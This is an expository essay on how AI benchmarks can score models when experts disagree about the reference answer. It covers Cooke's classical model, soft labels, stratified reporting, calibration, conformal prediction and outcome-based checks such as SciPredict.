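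Six of the seven experts' best estimates of the mean concentration in the air people breathed fell between 7 and 11 micrograms per cubic metre, but the experts differed strikingly in how uncertain they were. They also disagreed more about the highest exposures. Their best estimates of the level that only a tenth of people would exceed ranged from 12 to 26, again leaving out one expert. An answer key that recorded only the best estimates of the mean would make the experts seem to agree much more than they did.

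The researchers planned a second phase to check the judgements against air samples from a field survey in the same region. That check would cover only six quantities, a mean and a high-end figure for each of three settings. Even if an expert's 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated, the chance that all six contain the measured values is only 53%, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since an expert who overestimates benzene outdoors is likely to overestimate it indoors too.

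*Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene* (Lowry, Fritschi and colleagues, 2022) compared four hygienists' estimates of dust and silica exposure at an Australian mine with observed data. Most of the estimates were highly skewed, so a best guess with an equal margin on each side would have misrepresented them. This is a good reason to ask experts for separate low and high values.

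### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, the organisers decide how much to trust each expert by first testing them on *seed questions*, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The Dawid-Skene model instead infers an expert's reliability from agreement with other experts. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes Cooke's method.

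1. Experts answer both the seed questions and the target questions. For each quantity they give three values: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance.
2. The organisers count how many true answers to the seed questions fall into each of the four intervals these values create. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
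3. They calculate

   *D* = 2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

   where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the observed share in each interval and *p* is the expected share. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large, which the organisers read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
4. They calculate an information score, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are concentrated in a narrow range.
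5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.
6. They use the weights to average the experts' distributions for the target questions.

The table gives the calibration scores for five possible results on ten seed questions.

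| Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the fourth row is overconfident, because six of the ten answers fall outside the expert's ranges when only one should. The expert in the last row gives ranges that contain every answer, but always guesses too low.

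Calibration usually affects an expert's weight more than information does, because calibration scores vary much more between experts. Suppose a cautious expert scores 0.55 for calibration and 0.5 for information, and an overconfident one scores 0.002 and 2. Multiplying each expert's scores gives weights of 0.275 and 0.004 before any cutoff. The cautious expert gets almost 99% of the total weight, even though the other's information score is four times as high.

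### Does weighting by performance work?

The seed questions show that many experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom (26%) had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in a statistical test.

To find out whether experts differ in skill or only in luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel. A shuffled "expert" got one real expert's answer to the first question, possibly another's to the second, and so on. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score would beat those of 95% of the shuffled panels in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others.

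In 27 of the 45 earlier panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, the weighted combination of the experts' answers scored better (calibration times information) than both the equally weighted combination and the best single expert. In another 15, one expert received all the weight. But this comparison favours the weighted combination, because the organisers used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them.

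A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on this test in 26 of 33 studies in Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and in 42 of 49 in the later paper by Cooke and colleagues, which includes most of the same studies. The typical gain in the combined score was about 60%. This gain came from narrower distributions, since the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

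The same pattern appears in five panels on toxic substances, the first four from Cooke and Goossens and the fifth from Colson and Cooke. All the scores come from the same seed questions used to set the weights.

| Panel | Calibration, performance weights | Calibration, equal weights | Combined score, performance weights | Combined score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrylonitrile | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
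| Ammonia | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Sulphur trioxide | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Fine particles in air | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Arsenic in air | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Performance weights gave the better combined score on four of the five panels but didn't improve calibration on any of them. Narrower distributions help a regulator who has to choose a safety limit, but they are riskier in an answer key, because a model will lose points for reasonable answers if the distribution is too narrow.

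Performance weights also improved single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians was typically about 1.4 times as far from the truth as a performance-weighted average.

Cooke co-wrote all three of these papers, and other researchers have found weaker results. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen first tested the method by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found that performance weights had a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40.

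Colson and Cooke reply that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two should get equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails drops from 50% to 32% when the method has to predict the removed tail. The bias is real, but the example probably exaggerates it for panels with ten or more varied questions and several experts.

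### Few seed questions, and not quite the right ones

Most panels have only about ten seed questions, so one answer can change an expert's weight a lot. One panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible selection of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received no weight in some selections and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore support the method in general, not the weights in any particular study.

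The organisation that commissioned a study may also ask how an expert can be given no weight. Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that other experts have already contributed what that expert knows. This reply isn't convincing, because the model drops experts for poor calibration whether or not anyone else shares their knowledge. A toxicologist who is overconfident about numbers may still be the only panel member who knows about a flaw in an important study. Discussion before the final estimates, as in IDEA, gives the others a chance to learn about the flaw.

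The more serious objection is that experts who do well on the seed questions may not do well on the target question. Cooke and Goossens agree that the seed questions have to come from the experts' own field, because scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict performance there. Even questions from the right field don't always work. One panel on space debris had to estimate how many particles entered orbit in particular years, which its experts didn't know.

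Cooke and Goossens suggest that measurements of toxicity in other species can provide seed questions for experts assessing toxicity in people. These would show which toxicologists know the animal data and how well they judge their own uncertainty. But the toxicologists who disagreed about the solvent had read the same animal studies and differed over how strongly a mouse tumour suggests a risk to people. Seed questions about mice wouldn't test that judgement. Questions about chemicals that researchers have studied in both animals and exposed workers would be better, but there are few such chemicals, and most toxicologists already know the results.

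### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Without seed questions, the simplest approach is to average the experts' probabilities. Another is to average their *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability. This gives more influence to experts who are nearly certain, but it can't handle probabilities of 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. For the divided panel, the table uses nearby values instead.

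| Panel | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten say 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Six say 99%, four say 1% | 60% | 71% |
| Six say 99.9%, four say 0.1% | 60% | 80% |

Few experts could defend the difference between 99% and 99.9%, yet it raises the log-odds result from 71% to 80%. That shift is reasonable if near-certainty reflects strong evidence. But three quarters of the experts in Cooke and colleagues' studies failed the calibration test, so averaging probabilities seems the safer default when nobody has checked a panel's calibration.

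Both methods leave the first panel at 60%, which is right only if its members share the same evidence. If each expert had started at 50% and reached 60% from a separate, independent study, the ten studies together would justify a probability of about 98%. Toxicologists mostly read the same papers, so the right figure is probably much closer to 60%. The organisers can't tell from the probabilities alone how much evidence the experts share, so they need to ask what each one relied on.

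Averaging can also mislead when experts estimate quantities. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the full distributions keeps both possibilities. Hemming and colleagues still recommend averaging endpoints because it is quick and easy to explain, though they note that newer evidence counts against it.

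### Have AI benchmarks used experts' probabilities?

GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierScience, LifeSciBench and HealthBench all grade models against an answer key or a rubric rather than experts' probabilities. The 2026 comparison of models with dermatologists used skin photographs for which the dermatologists had recorded their confidence, but its reference answers were lists of diagnoses.

*Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) applied Cooke's model to 40 hazards, six of them chemical. Experts estimated how much of the disease from each hazard came through food, water, soil and other routes, giving 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each share. The team wrote 41 seed questions and used 13 of them for each combination of hazard and region. Some of the seed questions for the chemical panels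 were about aflatoxin, dioxins or heavy metals.

A benchmark maker could give a model the same seed questions as the experts and calculate its calibration score the same way. However, Nane and colleagues took the answers from public statistics and scientific papers, and a model might reproduce them from its training data, so unpublished measurements would make a better test.

The labor required is the main obstacle to using this method for a whole benchmark. Cooke and Goossens report that most of their studies took one to three person-months, and each covered a few dozen to a few hundred quantities. That is too much work for thousands of varied questions, but it would be manageable for a small set of contested ones, such as those that benchmark makers now discard because their experts disagree.

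## How should a model be scored when the reference is uncertain?

Most benchmarks score a model by how often it matches a single answer per item. If experts disagree about that answer, even a good expert gets a low score, and a weak model can look about as good as the expert. Evaluators can report contested items separately, replace the single answer with a soft label, or check whether the model agrees with a panel of experts as closely as a member of that panel does.

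### What would another expert score?

Suppose 60% of toxicologists would call a chemical a hazard, so the answer key is "hazard". A toxicologist picked at random has a 60% chance of matching the key, and will score about 60% over many such chemicals.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, turns this into a general rule. If a share *p* of experts backs the majority label, another expert from the same group has an expected accuracy of *p* when scored against that label. When *p* varies between items, the expert's expected accuracy is the average of *p* across them. On yes/no items, this accuracy approaches the 50% expected from a coin toss as *p* approaches 50%.

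On 100 items, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more when *p* is 60%, but is almost certain to do so when *p* is 90%.

The expert looks even worse when the finding is rare. Suppose a panel decides by majority vote that 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and another radiologist matches each label 90% of the time. That radiologist finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of the flagged X-rays count as correct. The radiologist's F1 score, which combines this 8% with the 90% of cases found, is 0.15.

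### A test on chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested the rule on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority vote was the reference. Averaged over the findings, three other radiologists who had read the same X-rays matched the reference 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% when they split three to two.

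The rule predicts 100% and 60%. Both predictions are off in the direction one would expect with a panel of five. Other radiologists might disagree even when all five agree, and some three-to-two splits come from X-rays that most radiologists would read the same way.

The gap between people and models was usually largest where the panel agreed. The table gives the accuracy of the three radiologists and Google's Gemini 3 at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

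| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 21 |

Unreliable labels shrink the gap between a better reader's score and a worse one's. Suppose one reader gives the profession's usual answer on 95% of yes/no items and another on 75%. If the reference matches the usual answer with probability *r*, and all the mistakes are independent, the two readers' scores differ by 20 × (2*r* − 1) points. With a perfect reference, the gap is 20 points. If the profession splits 60 to 40, the majority vote of a five-person panel matches the usual answer only 68% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 7 points. The contested X-rays could even reverse a ranking. On average, Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on X-rays where the panel had split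 three to two, but worse where the panel was unanimous.

One of the most striking results depends on very few X-rays. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's F1 score was 0.02 below the radiologists' overall, but 0.35 below on the 162 unanimous X-rays. Only about six of those showed an enlarged heart, so a few different readings would have changed the F1 score a lot. The gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6 points overall to 7 points on the unanimous X-rays.

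Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammogram readings, where a third label settled any disagreement between two doctors. They had no further doctor to compare with an AI system, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels behind the reference. The simulated doctor led the AI system by 25 points where the two doctors had disagreed and by 42 where they had agreed. This is weaker support than a comparison with a real doctor would give, because the simulated doctor was guaranteed to score 100% wherever the two doctors agreed.

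### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend stratified reporting, with a separate score for each level of expert agreement. The report should also include the number of opinions per item, the number of items in each group, and how many of those items are positive. They consider separate scores essential when even experts score low. For yes/no tasks, they advise against judging a model by its overall score alone when that score is below 80%.

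A model's overall score can hide a difference in performance that appears on cases where the reference experts agree. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a skin-diagnosis model on cases from Stanford Health Care, some photographed by clinic staff and some by patients. The correct diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions in 71% to 74% of cases, with no real difference between the two kinds of photograph. But where all three reference dermatologists agreed, the figure was 82% for clinic photographs and 72% for patients' photographs. The dermatologists who had originally handled the cases scored above 90% on both.

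Stratified reporting needs several opinions per item, because a single expert's label or an adjudicator's decision doesn't show whether experts agree. Small panels often put items in the wrong group. On a question that splits the field 70 to 30, even a panel of five will be unanimous 17% of the time.

The questions on which experts agree unanimously are the best ones for comparing two models, but they are also the ones on which the field needs the least help. A developer who reports only those results is excluding disputed questions, just as some benchmarks do.

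### Scoring against a soft label

Contested items become more useful if the model states a probability and the reference is a soft label. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 in favour of "hazard". One way to score the model is to pick an expert at random and calculate the squared error (the Brier score) against that expert's answer. A model that says 60% has an expected error of

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

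A model that says 100% has an expected error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Plain accuracy gives the two models the same score, because both favour the majority label. The last column of the table uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's answer. Lower is better for both the expected error and the logarithmic score.

| Model's probability of "hazard" | Plain accuracy | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic score |
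|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | wrong | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 51% | right | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | right | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | right | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100% | right | 0.40 | infinite |

Both are *strictly proper* scoring rules, meaning a model gets its best expected score only when its probabilities match the experts' actual split. They also rank the model that assigned 40% above the one that assigned 90%, even though plain accuracy marks the first model wrong.

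A panel of three or five gives only a rough estimate of how the whole profession would split, but this matters less than it might seem. If the profession's share is *q*, the panel has *n* members and the model says *p*, the expected squared distance between the model's probability and the panel's share is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*

The second term is the same for every model, so a small panel still ranks models fairly over many items, but it can't show how well a model did on any one item.

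Elangovan and colleagues doubt that soft labels solve the problem, and argue that an expert can still look no better than chance on a contested dataset. They are nearly right about experts who give a single answer. On the 60-to-40 item, such an expert has an expected squared error of 0.48, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. Even when models give probabilities, one that always gives 50% scores only 0.01 worse on this item than one that gives the exact split. If experts split 90 to 10, the difference grows to 0.16. Soft labels can therefore expose an overconfident model on contested items, but they do little to distinguish a knowledgeable model from one that always gives 50%.

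### Ranking metrics with partial labels

Many medical models give each image a score and let the hospital choose the threshold above which an image is flagged as positive. The usual measure of such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, by Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, describes a version that counts each image as positive in proportion to the share of experts who called it positive.

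If *pᵢ* is that share for image *i*, each pair in which the model ranks image *j* above image *i* contributes *pⱼ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The soft AUROC is the sum of these contributions divided by (sum of all *p*) × (sum of all 1 − *p*).

For example, suppose all the experts call image A positive, 60% call B positive and none call C positive. The ranking A, B, C gets (0.4 + 1 + 0.6)/(1.6 × 1.4), or 0.89, and the ranking B, A, C gets 0.71. With majority labels, A and B are both positive, so both rankings get 1. The best possible soft score can be below 1, as it is here, so it makes no sense to compare a soft score with an ordinary one.

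Lionetti and colleagues compared simple classifiers built on four image-recognition networks, using skin images and two sets of chest X-rays. Soft metrics often changed which network ranked first. Their rankings also varied less when the researchers resampled the experts' opinions, probably because one changed vote can flip a three-to-two majority label but moves a soft label by only a fifth. With only four networks per task, small differences in score could easily reorder them, so the results are better evidence that the choice of metric matters than that any particular network is best.

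### Comparing the model with a held-out expert

A model's score against majority labels is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual annotators also disagree with the majority, so nobody knows the highest realistic score for a given task. A score of 70% might be poor on one dataset and as good as any expert's on another.

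One solution is to hold out one expert, build the reference from the others, and score both the expert and the model against it. Dolphin and Knowles did this in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*. For each of 78 cases, they held out each of the three dermatologists in turn and combined the other two lists of diagnoses into a reference, which gave 234 comparisons. If the held-out dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, only the model's first two were counted. The results below are for models that saw only the photographs.

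| What counts as a match | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on at least one peer's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis is on at least one peer's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both peers' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First diagnosis is the peers' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

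Dolphin and Knowles concluded that the best model essentially equals an individual dermatologist on the strictest measures. But a dermatologist matches the reference less than a third of the time on those measures, so a good dermatologist has little room to stand out. On the loosest measure, where dermatologists did much better, Gemini trailed them by 6 points. The strict measures can still be used to detect a weak model, since GPT-4o-mini was more than 11 points behind on both.

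The sample is also small. If the three comparisons on each case count as one, the 95% margin of error on the dermatologists' 28.6% is about 10 points either way. The scoring gave no credit for near misses, and the list of conditions has four separate entries for fungal infections that differ only by where they are on the body. About a tenth of Claude's diagnoses didn't match any entry and counted as wrong. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered its score on the last measure by about 5 points. None of the three models was its developer's top model.

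Statisticians have turned the same idea into formal tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) holds out each annotator in turn and tests whether the model agrees with the rest about as well as that annotator does. It requires the same annotators to label every item, which large projects seldom manage. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the researchers are confident that the swap increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, they must be confident that the mixed panel's alpha is above 0.56.

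Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 95 if each used the best of five prompting methods. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the model to preserve.

### Does expert agreement cap a model's score?

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test a belief held by many researchers, that a model can't agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. On this view, a model that matches the experts' level of agreement has done as well as possible on that dataset.

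In one simulation, two annotators labeled items "yes" or "no" partly at random, with "yes" becoming more likely as one feature of the item increased. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these noisy labels then labeled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' score against each other was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the two annotators.

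The model wins just by being consistent, as a model grader can when its verdicts are compared with physicians'. The table shows how large this advantage is for yes/no items. Its "consistent model" always gives the answer most of the profession would give.

| Profession's split | Who answers | Matches a random expert | Matches the majority of five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | Another expert | 52% | 54% |
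| 60 to 40 | Consistent model | 60% | 68% |
| 90 to 10 | Another expert | 82% | 89% |
| 90 to 10 | Consistent model | 90% | 99% |

A model's score still has a ceiling, but it is higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. A model can match a randomly chosen expert's answer only as often as experts give the most popular answer. When the label is a panel's majority vote, the limit depends on the panel's size. If experts overall split 60 to 40, the limit is 68% for a panel of five and approaches 100% as the panel grows.

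Richie and colleagues then tested combinations of more consistent annotators, different thresholds for "yes" among annotators, noise in the model's answers, and information that the annotators used but the model lacked. The model did better than the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. One combination they considered realistic had a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds, and a model that lacked a minor piece of information. The model usually did worse than the annotators when its answers were noisy and it lacked information that mattered to them. Annotator agreement and model performance were also correlated (0.48 in the first experiment), which may be why people mistake agreement for a limit on performance.

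Elangovan and colleagues reply that if 60% of experts back each majority label, any classifier has an expected accuracy of 60%. On 100 items, scores between 50% and 70% are then unsurprising, so a model may beat the experts by luck. Luck can explain a single close result, but not an advantage that persists over 100 repetitions. The claim about "any classifier" is also too broad. It holds for a classifier whose answers vary in the same way as the experts', but a model that consistently gives the popular answer can do better. Their warning that a high score on contested items is poor evidence of skill is better supported, since the weak models in their study also beat radiologists on some of those items.

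Agreement with experts can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than they are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from the fact that researchers can observe how often annotators agree but not how often they are right. Suppose two equally accurate experts agree on 82% of yes/no items, and a model agrees with each of them on 86%. If all three make mistakes independently, the experts are right 90% of the time and the model 95%. But if the model learned from the experts' labels or textbooks, it may agree with them because it repeats their errors.

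### Calibration against majority labels

A doctor who reads that a model is 90% sure of a diagnosis will expect such diagnoses to be right nine times in ten. Developers often adjust a model's probabilities after training to meet this expectation. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled items, whose labels are usually majority votes.

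*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why calibrating models against the majority label makes them overconfident. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 in favor of the same label on every image in a group of similar images. A model that is 100% sure of that label looks perfectly calibrated, even though a randomly chosen expert would disagree with it 30% of the time.

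In an artificial dataset with one such group, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. (Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it matches the label.) Against labels drawn from the experts' actual split, the same adjustment increased the error from 6.26% to 9.64%, which a developer who checked only the majority labels would have missed.

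Fitting the temperature to soft labels fixes this. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, with about 50 labels each, it raised one network's temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 and cut the calibration error against people's labels from 4.29% to 1.51%. Using one randomly chosen person's label per picture worked just as well, because single labels over many pictures still reflect roughly how often people disagree, and the model's confidence can be fitted to that. For calibration, one expert's answer per item can therefore be more useful than the majority vote of five, which removes the disagreement.

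A more flexible method fitted to soft labels cut the error by 55% to 87% across four datasets, compared with ordinary temperature scaling. When fitted to majority labels, the same method did slightly worse than temperature scaling on images and a language task, which suggests that the choice of labels was the main problem. For developers who have only majority labels, Tao and colleagues suggest moving some of each label's probability to the other answers, in proportion to the model's average uncertainty. This cut the error by 9% to 77%.

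The evidence for medicine is indirect because both medical datasets paired skin images with artificial opinions. For the larger one, a computer generated nine opinions per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. Every melanoma therefore had the same amount of built-in doubt, however clear the photograph was.

Temperature scaling also can't help much if a model's confidence carries no information. Dolphin and Knowles asked their three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratings for a first diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and were only weakly correlated with the dermatologists' confidence about the same case (0.05 to 0.18). Lowering every rating would correct the average, but a clinic still couldn't use the ratings to decide which cases to send to a doctor.

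### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Instead of one diagnosis with a probability, a model can return a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing these sets that comes with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, a developer who accepts a miss rate of α does the following:

1. Take *n* labelled items that the model did not train on, and record the probability the model gave to each item's label.
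2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest, and use the one in position α(*n* + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. With 99 items and α = 0.1, this is the tenth lowest.
3. For each new item, return every answer whose probability is at least the threshold.

The prediction sets contain the label at least 90% of the time however poor the model is, but a poor model needs larger sets. The proof assumes only that the new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. The 90% is an average over all items, so the rate can be lower on difficult ones.

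The guarantee applies only to the kind of label the developer used. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 on every item, and the model correctly assigns the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With majority labels, every recorded probability is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 and each set contains only the more popular answer. The sets always contain the majority label, but they contain a random expert's answer only 60% of the time. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) found a similar shortfall with real skin conditions. When they used majority-style labels to choose sets with 72% coverage, coverage of the experts' own diagnoses fell short by 10% on average.

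Their fix, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces each majority label with one or more labels drawn at random from the item's soft label. In the 60-to-40 example, about 40% of the drawn labels are the less popular answer, so the threshold falls to 0.4 and each prediction set contains both answers.

Drawing several labels per item makes the result depend less on chance, but it complicates the proof. The repeated copies of an item are not separate items, as the usual proof requires. Researchers have found several ways around this:

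| Method | Guaranteed coverage | With α = 0.1 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawn label per item | 1 − α | 90% | Result varies with the draw |
| Several labels, averaged | 1 − 2α | 80% | Weak guarantee, though coverage is about 90% in practice |
| Several labels, with a correction from a second set of items | (1 − α)(1 − δ) | 89.1% if δ = 0.01 | Needs some of the labelled items for the correction |
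| Several labels, combining the sets | 1 − α | 90% | Larger sets |
| E-values | 1 − α | 90% | Sets can be larger than necessary |

The first three come from Stutz and colleagues. In the third, δ is the probability of a wrong correction that the developer is willing to accept. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) uses the fourth, which builds a separate set from each round of draws and keeps every answer that appears in at least one set. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) compares a new item's score with the average of the earlier scores instead of ranking it among them. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which holds very generally but often gives a loose bound.

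Researchers have started to use these methods with language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B assigned nearly all its probability to a single answer when predicting review scores. The paper uses the Monte Carlo version wherever an item has several labels.

All five guarantees concern the labels experts would give, not the truth. Stutz and colleagues say a guarantee about the patient's actual condition is impossible here because the data never include it. If every dermatologist mistakes a certain melanoma for a mole, a set containing only "mole" counts as a success.

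### Is matching the experts the same as being right?

The main objection to soft labels is that they reward a model for predicting what experts think. Suppose 60% of experts think a solvent causes cancer at a given dose, 40% think it doesn't, and a later study shows that it doesn't. A model that assigned a 60% probability to the solvent causing cancer has an expected squared error of 0.24 against the experts and 0.36 against the truth. A model that assigned 0% has errors of 0.60 and 0, so the soft label ranks the two models in the wrong order.

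Defenders of soft labels can answer that the majority label does no better, since it would have marked the second model simply wrong. Until the study appears, nobody can tell whether that model's confidence was justified, and most models that express certainty about disputed questions are probably overconfident. This is a good reason to prefer a soft label to a majority label when there is nothing better, but not to use either when a biopsy, a measurement or a proof is available.

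Another defence is that there is no single truth to miss. Tao and colleagues call a label drawn from the experts' split the "true label", and regard such disagreement as a property of the task rather than as noise. But a skin lesion either is a melanoma or isn't, even if the photograph can't show which. A model that matches the dermatologists' split has predicted their judgements well, and it would be clearer to call this agreement with experts than accuracy.

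Votes are also a poor substitute for probabilities on scientific questions. If every member of a panel is 60% sure that the solvent causes cancer, they all vote "yes" and the soft label is 100%. A model that assigns 60%, the same probability as every expert, then scores worse than one that assigns 100%. Scoring the model against the experts' stated probabilities avoids this.

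## How can models be checked and overseen when experts cannot settle the answer?

Suppose that 10% of an answer key is wrong. A model that is always right scores 90%, while a model that always gives the experts' answer, mistakes included, scores 100%. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model therefore picks the worse one, and training a model on the key rewards it for copying the mistakes.

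Less extreme models show the same effect. The table compares an independent model with a copying model on yes/no items, again with 10% of the keys wrong. Both models are right on 97% of the items with correct keys. On the items with wrong keys, the independent model is right 97% of the time, while the copying model repeats the experts' mistake 80% of the time.

| | Score against the key | Share of answers that are right |
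|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 87.6% | 97.0% |
| Copying model | 95.3% | 89.3% |

If a later version of the copying model stopped repeating the experts' mistakes, its score would drop by almost 8 points, and its developer would probably look for a bug.

Random errors in an answer key do less damage than systematic ones. A model can't learn to predict a tired annotator's slips because they follow no pattern, so on new items they lower every good model's score by about the same amount. But a model can learn to repeat a textbook misconception, which does follow a pattern, and its training data probably included the textbook.

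Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably check themselves.

### Outcomes instead of opinions

One approach is to test a model's answer directly instead of comparing it with expert opinion. Evaluators can run the experiment, track the patient's outcome, or have a computer check a proof, so that the model isn't rewarded for copying the experts' mistakes.

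Each of these checks has gaps. Following patients takes years, and once a surgeon removes a suspicious mole, no one can observe how it would have developed. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement matches the original question.

*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, tests whether models can predict experimental results. Its 405 questions come from physics, biology and chemistry papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, which the researchers considered too recent for the models to have seen in training. The model reads a description of the experiment and predicts the result without access to the web. One question asks which of several chemicals that protect cells during freezing will give marine worm larvae the best survival after thawing, and the correct answer is that they all did equally well.

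The 15 models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions, and experts in the relevant subfields were right on about 20%. An answer key made from those experts' predictions would have been wrong on about four in five questions. But the experts knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought the result could be predicted without running the experiment, and about 5% of the time when they thought it couldn't. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they were very confident. The newest of these models is from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

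Experts still shaped the answer key by choosing the options for the multiple-choice questions, setting the range of acceptable values for the numerical ones, and writing rubrics for the free-form ones. Gemini 3 Pro graded the free-form answers and was also one of the best-scoring models, although Sehwag and colleagues found no significant change in the rankings when GPT-5.2 did the grading.

A published result can also fail to repeat, as the rabbit eye tests often did. If two runs of an experiment with a yes/no result agree 75% of the time, even a model that always predicts the more common result will match a single published run only about 85% of the time. The questions become less useful as tests over time, because later models may train on the papers that contain the answers.

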